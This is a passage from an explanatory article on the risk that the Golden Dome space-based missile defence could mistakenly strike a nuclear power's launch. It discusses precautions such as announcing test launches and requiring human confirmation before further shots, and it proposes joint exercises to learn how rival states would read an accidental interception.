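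A mistake by Golden Dome's space layer could directly involve a nuclear power, for example if an interceptor destroyed a Russian or Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, or a test missile. Even a correct shot at a North Korean missile in its boost phase could drop a live warhead on a third country, a problem that the American Physical Society's study raised. Foreign officers might also mistake an interceptor leaving its orbit for an attack on their satellites, especially since the Secretary of the Air Force announced in September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit for use against hostile action in space.

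Some precautions can be taken before an interceptor is fired. States can announce test launches, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do for long-range missiles. Planners can bar automatic fire along the usual launch routes of nuclear powers, which reduces mistakes but may leave a path for an attack. They can also separate the defence's alert level from that of nuclear forces, so that a false alarm in one doesn't raise the alert level of the other.

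Other precautions apply in the minutes after a first shot. The software could hold its second shot until a person confirms the first, which on Gettysburg might have spared the crew of the following jet a near miss. In a real attack by fast missiles, though, the defenders could lose their only chance of another interception during that pause. A government could also prepare to tell the other side at once what happened and share tracking data to support its account. It would need a way to check the facts quickly, because the first US account of the Vincennes shooting was badly wrong.

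The evidence is thinnest on how a rival state would interpret a mistaken interception. Researchers have only a few real incidents to compare, and most involved a single aircraft or a false alarm that ended before anyone fired. Officials from rival states could run joint exercises that begin with a mistaken interception and see which messages the other side believes, and how quickly. If the exercises showed that a rival could not tell an accident from an attack within the time its own forces have to respond, that would be a strong reason to keep requiring a person to approve boost-phase shots near nuclear powers, even if the defence then needed more interceptors or let some missiles past the first layer.
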